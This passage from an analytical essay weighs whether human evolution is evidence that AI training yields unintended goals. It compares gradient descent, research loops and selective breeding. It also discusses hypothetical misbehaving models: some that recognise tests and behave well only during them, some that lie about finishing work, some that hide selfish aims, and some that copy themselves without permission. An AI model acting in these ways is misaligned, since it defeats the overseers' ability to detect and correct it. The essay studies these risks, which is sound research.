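Some critics also doubt that humans diverged very far. The essay points out that selection favors traits, not molecules of DNA, and that most people do want a future with descendants who resemble them. A commenter replied that humans have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, points out that farmers say they breed cows for milk, although one could equally say that they breed them for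 fitness. If we speak as the farmers do, natural selection bred humans to mate, hunt, make allies and avoid disease, and people do want most of those things. Both points shrink the gap in premise 2 but don't close it, and the argument needs only some gap that widens in new surroundings.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope accepts that humans don't pursue genetic fitness but denies that this is evidence about AI. Natural selection could change only the genome, which sets up a learner with drives such as hunger and fear. Experience then shaped the adult mind, which selection could not edit. Pope thinks the human outcome is an easily predicted result of this two-level process. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights that produce a model's behavior.

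According to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, developers would repeat evolution's failure for the same reasons only if they built an inner learner whose own training signal leaves out what they want, gave it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision or intervention. Natural selection, similarly, never intervenes when a child is learning something that will reduce its fitness. Pope presents building AI this way as an obviously dangerous design choice.

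Measured in bits, AI development comes close to meeting the condition about imbalance. Pretraining wrote over a million times as many bits into Chinchilla as researchers select for a model, and an adult's synapses might have room for roughly a million times as many bits as the functional part of the genome. AI development has no such imbalance in compute. But in terms of information, AI development and human evolution both have a weak outer loop around a powerful learner, so the weakness of the research loop can't make the argument fail.

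Pope's other two conditions matter more. Developers write the training signal for gradient descent, and they can stop a run, test the model and change the data. Natural selection could not intervene like this during a person's childhood.

Evolution also couldn't have made people value genetic fitness, because nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, and selection can't favor a trait that no one has. Hubinger and colleagues had argued similarly in 2019 that for early humans to care about fitness directly, their genome would have had to encode a model of DNA and of how their actions affected its spread. Pain and the taste of food take much less information to specify because they are tied to the senses. These drives also save a lot of thinking, since a child without them would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later.

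If natural selection was bound to fail, its failure is weak evidence about other processes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful training processes usually produce unintended goals. Suppose also that humans were 95% likely to end up caring mainly about things other than fitness if that is true, and 90% likely if it is false, because of the genome's limits. Observing that they did raises the 50% to only 51%. If the 90% were 50% instead, the result would be 66%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is over how likely the human outcome was even if training processes don't usually produce unintended goals. Critics of Pope are right that the human case must count for something, because people would have found it reassuring if humans had turned out to care mainly about fitness, but it may count for very little.

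*The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that evolution's failure might show that choosing only an AI's architecture and hyperparameters can't give it the right goals, but that nobody is trying to do it that way. This is the conclusion that best fits the view that the research loop is weak.

Pope also rejects the usual description of contraception as a trained system meeting new conditions. People alive today never lived in the ancestral environment but learned from scratch in the modern one, so they are fresh learners with new data. This is correct, but it isn't especially comforting, because it means that a learner's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, and AI developers change those details with every model.

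### Which misalignment the human case illustrates

The choice between Buckman's mapping and Byrnes's determines what kind of failure human evolution is an example of.

| | Gradient descent as natural selection | Research loop as natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of fitness | The training goal | What researchers want |
| Counterpart of human drives | The model's own goals | The reward and training data |
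| Kind of misalignment | Inner | Outer |
| Information supplied | Gigabytes from text, up to about a megabyte from rewards | Up to about 10,000 bits |

If the research loop plays the role of natural selection in the analogy, then the rewards that researchers write correspond to sweetness, pain and affection. Those feelings were imperfect proxies for fitness, just as a score on a software test is an imperfect proxy for good software. The human case is then evidence of the danger of choosing a bad training goal, but not direct evidence about whether a model will adopt the goal it is given.

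For that second question, the closest human comparison is between a person's values and their own reward system, which Pope's essay recommends as far more informative than the comparison with evolution. It covers billions of lifetimes instead of the evolution of one species, and scientists can study it as it happens. People's values usually have a lot to do with what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a world without them.

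Even so, people's goals don't perfectly match their reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family, although pressing it would maximize their reward. Pope counts this as inner misalignment too. The closer comparison therefore still supports the cautious form of premise 4, that a learner's goals may differ from its reward, but it gives less support to the claim that the two will be unrelated.

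### Gradient descent as the selector

Defenders of the argument can reply that the research loop was never part of it. In Hubinger and colleagues' account, the outer optimizer is normally gradient descent. The programmers choose the training goal but can't directly set the goal the network develops. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* likewise holds that gradient descent does all the detailed engineering. If so, premise 3 doesn't depend on how many bits researchers select.

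This reply succeeds against anyone who dismisses the argument merely because researchers select few bits. But it also means that the argument depends on a similarity between natural selection and gradient descent, which supply very different amounts of information. All of an animal's traits had to share the few bits that selection gained per generation, while pretraining scores a model on every token. The dialogue's optimist argues that such dense supervision tightly constrains the result. Natural selection depends only on surviving offspring, so it keeps whatever odd drives happen to work, while developers can specify billions of inputs and the output they expect for each.

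Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck. He dismissed it as a rationalization that ignores the one observed case of an outer process producing general intelligence. That is too quick, because the size of the bottleneck is part of the explanation of why that case turned out as it did. There is a better answer, though, and it comes from how training chooses among networks. Hubinger and colleagues summarize it in two lines:

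θ* = the weights θ that maximize the expected value of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the behavior π that maximizes the expected value of O_mesa, given θ

O_base is the training goal, O_mesa is the network's own goal, and π_θ is the behavior of a network with weights θ. O_mesa doesn't appear in the first line. Training scores the behavior, so two goals that lead to the same behavior get the same score.

For example, an agent might get a reward whenever a lamp is lit, and pressing a button might always light the lamp ten seconds later. The agent will act the same way whether it wants light or wants to press the button. The timing of the reward shows which goal is being rewarded, since the reward arrives when the lamp lights rather than when the button is pressed, but training that selects only for behavior doesn't use that information.

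The total number of bits a model absorbs is therefore a poor measure of how precisely training fixes its goals. If 1,000 different goals would all lead to good behavior in training, picking out one takes about 10 bits. An example supplies some of those bits only if the goals call for different actions in it. A billion mazes with red doors don't help distinguish "reach doors" from "reach red things", but a few mazes with blue doors can be enough. The gigabytes from pretraining make gradient descent much less like natural selection. This weakens premise 3, but by less than the amount of data alone would suggest.

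When the data leave several possibilities open, the outcome depends on which one is easiest for training to find. Neural networks tend to find simple solutions. The dialogue's optimist cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Researchers examined its internals and found that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition instead of memorizing answers. The pessimist accepts this but replies that the result covers one task and one training method, and doesn't show that a network will learn the goal its trainers intended. Hubinger and colleagues expect simplicity to favor the wrong goals. There are many more of them, so some will probably be simpler than the right one.

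Language models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "harm" during pretraining, before anyone rewards them for behaving well. Early humans had no comparable grasp of fitness, which was a hard concept to encode. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues that learning such concepts early makes them more likely to shape a model's motivations, though he grants that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. This early learning is the best reason to think that premise 3 is weaker for language models than for AI in general.

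Reinforcement learning again reduces the contrast between training and evolution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards contained at most 0.7 megabytes, while Worden's upper estimate for the entire design of the human brain is 1.25 megabytes. A long attempt at a problem can also end in a single pass or fail, much as a whole life ends in one count of offspring. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether long chains of reasoning recreate the conditions that Pope thought no sane developer would create. Another commenter pointed out that gradient descent can adjust a model using the contents of its reasoning, whereas natural selection can't write what an animal saw into its offspring's genes. That commenter added that the model keeps the concepts it learned in pretraining, so it doesn't start each attempt from nothing.

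The first difference is smaller when the only reward comes at the end, because gradient descent then makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including any dishonest ones. So premise 3 is weakest for pretraining and gets stronger as developers rely more on reinforcement learning with rare rewards.

### Few bits for correcting mistakes

A weak research loop could also make misalignment worse, because researchers who learn little from each model might fail to notice or fix bad goals. Two works come close to this argument. In a list written for MIRI, Yudkowsky claims that nobody has a systematic way to get "any bits of information into the inner system", as opposed to its outward behavior. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist supposes that humanity's survival depends on specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals and expects current methods to supply only a few. (The dialogue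 gives the probability of hitting this target by chance as one in 10³⁶, but that would be about 120 bits. For 100 bits, it is about one in 10³⁰.) Neither work connects the problem to the number of bits researchers select, so that step is an inference.

Researchers may struggle to supply 100 bits of selection on goals, even though they select thousands of bits per model generation. Most of their choices aim at lower loss, higher scores or lower costs, and tests of behavior reveal little about goals. Suppose half of all models have a bad goal, and that a model with a bad goal fails a certain test 1% of the time while a model with a good goal never fails. One run of that test gives, on average, 0.005 bits of information about whether a model's goal is bad.

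Researchers can run many tests, however. If the results were independent, 300 such tests would expose 95% of the bad models. But no number of tests would expose a model that recognized them and behaved well in all of them. The quality of the tests therefore matters much more than the total number of bits the research loop selects.

Correcting a known problem may also take few bits of information from researchers. If they find that a model lies about finishing its work, deciding to penalize such lies is a small choice, and gradient descent then determines which weights change and by how much. But the researchers need examples that separate honesty from looking honest, or they will train the model to lie more carefully.

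Corrections can also keep working on later models. Pope lists alignment techniques alongside recent advances in capability and expects little conflict between them. For instance, a method for training on human feedback should still work after developers change how they divide compute between model size and the amount of training text, though a new architecture might force them to retune some settings. Pope makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. If Pope is right, researchers don't have to rediscover every correction for each model, and even a slow research loop can accumulate useful ones. Critics reply that Pope's examples come from models of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones.

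The research loop responds to problems faster than natural selection does. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three human generations ago. By the classic limit of one bit per generation, selection can have added fewer than three bits of information since then. AI developers can change a model's training within weeks of finding a fault, but that advantage would disappear if an AI's abilities or surroundings changed within days.

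A shortage of attempts is a more serious problem than a shortage of bits. Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed on the first try with an AI capable of killing everyone, because no one would survive a failure to learn from it. A leading company has trained only about ten generations of models, and tens of thousands of small experiments don't replace full-sized attempts if dangerous behavior appears only in large, capable models. This concern is about how much damage a stray goal could do, whereas premise 3 is about how likely one is to arise.

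### The reward as a small choice with large effects

The few bits that researchers select include those that specify the reward, which may affect a model's values much more than their number suggests. The bug that reversed the sign of a reward changed a single bit, and it trained a model to write the worst text it could. Pope expects that replacing one optimizer with another would hardly change how nice a language model is, and considers architecture, unlike training data, to be neutral about values. A model's goals may therefore depend heavily on a few choices about data and rewards, and little on most of the bits that researchers select by experiment.

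This leverage counts against the idea that the research loop is too weak to matter. It also makes the loop more like natural selection under Byrnes's mapping, since natural selection influenced human values mainly through drives that take little information to specify. The concern then shifts from inner to outer misalignment. One reason for concern, from MIRI's list, is that people who rate a model's answers make systematic errors. A model that learns exactly what raters reward will learn those errors too, and a capable one may find answers that exploit them.

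Researchers still have two advantages over natural selection. They choose a reward because they expect it to produce behavior they want, and they can compare the result with their intention and revise the reward. In evolution, no process checked in advance whether hunger would serve fitness. But these advantages are limited, because even a well-chosen reward affects the model only through gradient descent. For example, the agent that wanted to press buttons developed that goal even though it received exactly the reward its designers intended.

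The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* uses bits to argue that this is tolerable. If pretraining supplies most of the information, a model solves problems largely by copying human ways of thinking, and a little reinforcement learning only steers it. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, based on how much more likely the new model is to give its answers than the pretrained model was. This penalizes strange behavior heavily, because the pretrained model would rarely produce it. For example, if the pretrained model would give some answer one time in a billion, training the new model to give it every time incurs a penalty of log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits.

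The penalty is a good reason for some confidence, though it protects less if developers relax it to let reinforcement learning go further. The small share of bits is not a good reason, because a little information can change a model a lot. Morris and colleagues made a model much better at word problems by training only 13 parameters. A similarly small amount of information might redirect a model's goals, since pretraining also teaches it how liars and manipulators behave.

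Researchers can also use a few bits well by choosing what situations to train on. Adding blue doors to the mazes takes hardly any information, yet it rules out the goal of reaching red things. But researchers can't add a distinction they haven't thought of, and a capable model may face situations that its developers never imagined. Because researchers' small choices have large effects, premise 4 is less likely to be true when they anticipate the right differences, and more likely when they reward the wrong thing.

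### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich instead compare AI development to the domestication of animals, which they judge by how far people control reproduction. People decide which dogs breed, but most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are only partly domesticated by this standard. People also decide which AI models to develop, copy and release, and GPT-5 did not result from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

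Boudry and Friederich direct this argument against Dan Hendrycks, who expects competition among AI systems to favor selfish ones over many generations. Blind selection often does favor selfishness, but breeders can select for the opposite, and for centuries they have killed or declined to breed dogs that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

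The small number of releases is a further reason to doubt Hendrycks's argument. If a company chose the best of 16 finished models in every generation, it would apply 4 bits of selection each time, or 40 bits over ten generations, for all traits together. That is very little for building a complicated instinct step by step. A weak loop therefore undercuts the evolutionary argument about selection across releases, but not the one about inner misalignment.

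Gradient descent could produce an unintended goal within a single training run, before people have any trained models to choose between. Boudry and Friederich discuss a model that already has selfish aims, understands how people choose between models and hides those aims. They reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but under the inner-misalignment argument, such aims could come from gradient descent itself. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their case doesn't rule out every catastrophe involving deception.

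*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* applies the comparison to the training run itself, arguing against Yudkowsky and Soares that training resembles breeding because developers choose the environment. That makes premise 3 a claim about breeding, which has a mixed record. People have bred loyal dogs and productive cattle, and the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* would expect dogs bred for intelligence and friendliness to stay roughly friendly after they surpassed humans. The pessimist cites cases where breeding failed. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got bullies that made their neighbors lay less. In both cases, selection produced the trait people measured, along with side effects they hadn't considered.

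Such side effects could become more common if companies selected more strongly across releases. Selection would only have to pick out a model in which gradient descent had already produced a harmful trait. If one candidate in 16 flattered and manipulated people, and users preferred it, 4 bits of selection would be enough to pick it for release. Developers could then pass the trait on by training the next model on its answers.

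Market competition doesn't necessarily push in that direction. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators punished accidents. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. But they note that AI has far more uses than an airliner, so it can fail in far more ways, and that engineers understand much less about how it works. They compare developers to plant breeders before genetics, who could select for traits they could see but sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

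If AI systems began to copy themselves without human permission, selection would start to favor whatever helped them survive and spread. Boudry and Friederich call such copying "going feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous if the copies varied and competed for computing power and money. Selection could also be fast. With one generation a day, even the classic limit of 1 bit per generation would allow 365 bits a year, close to the 500 bits that a leading company's researchers select by experiment in about the same time.
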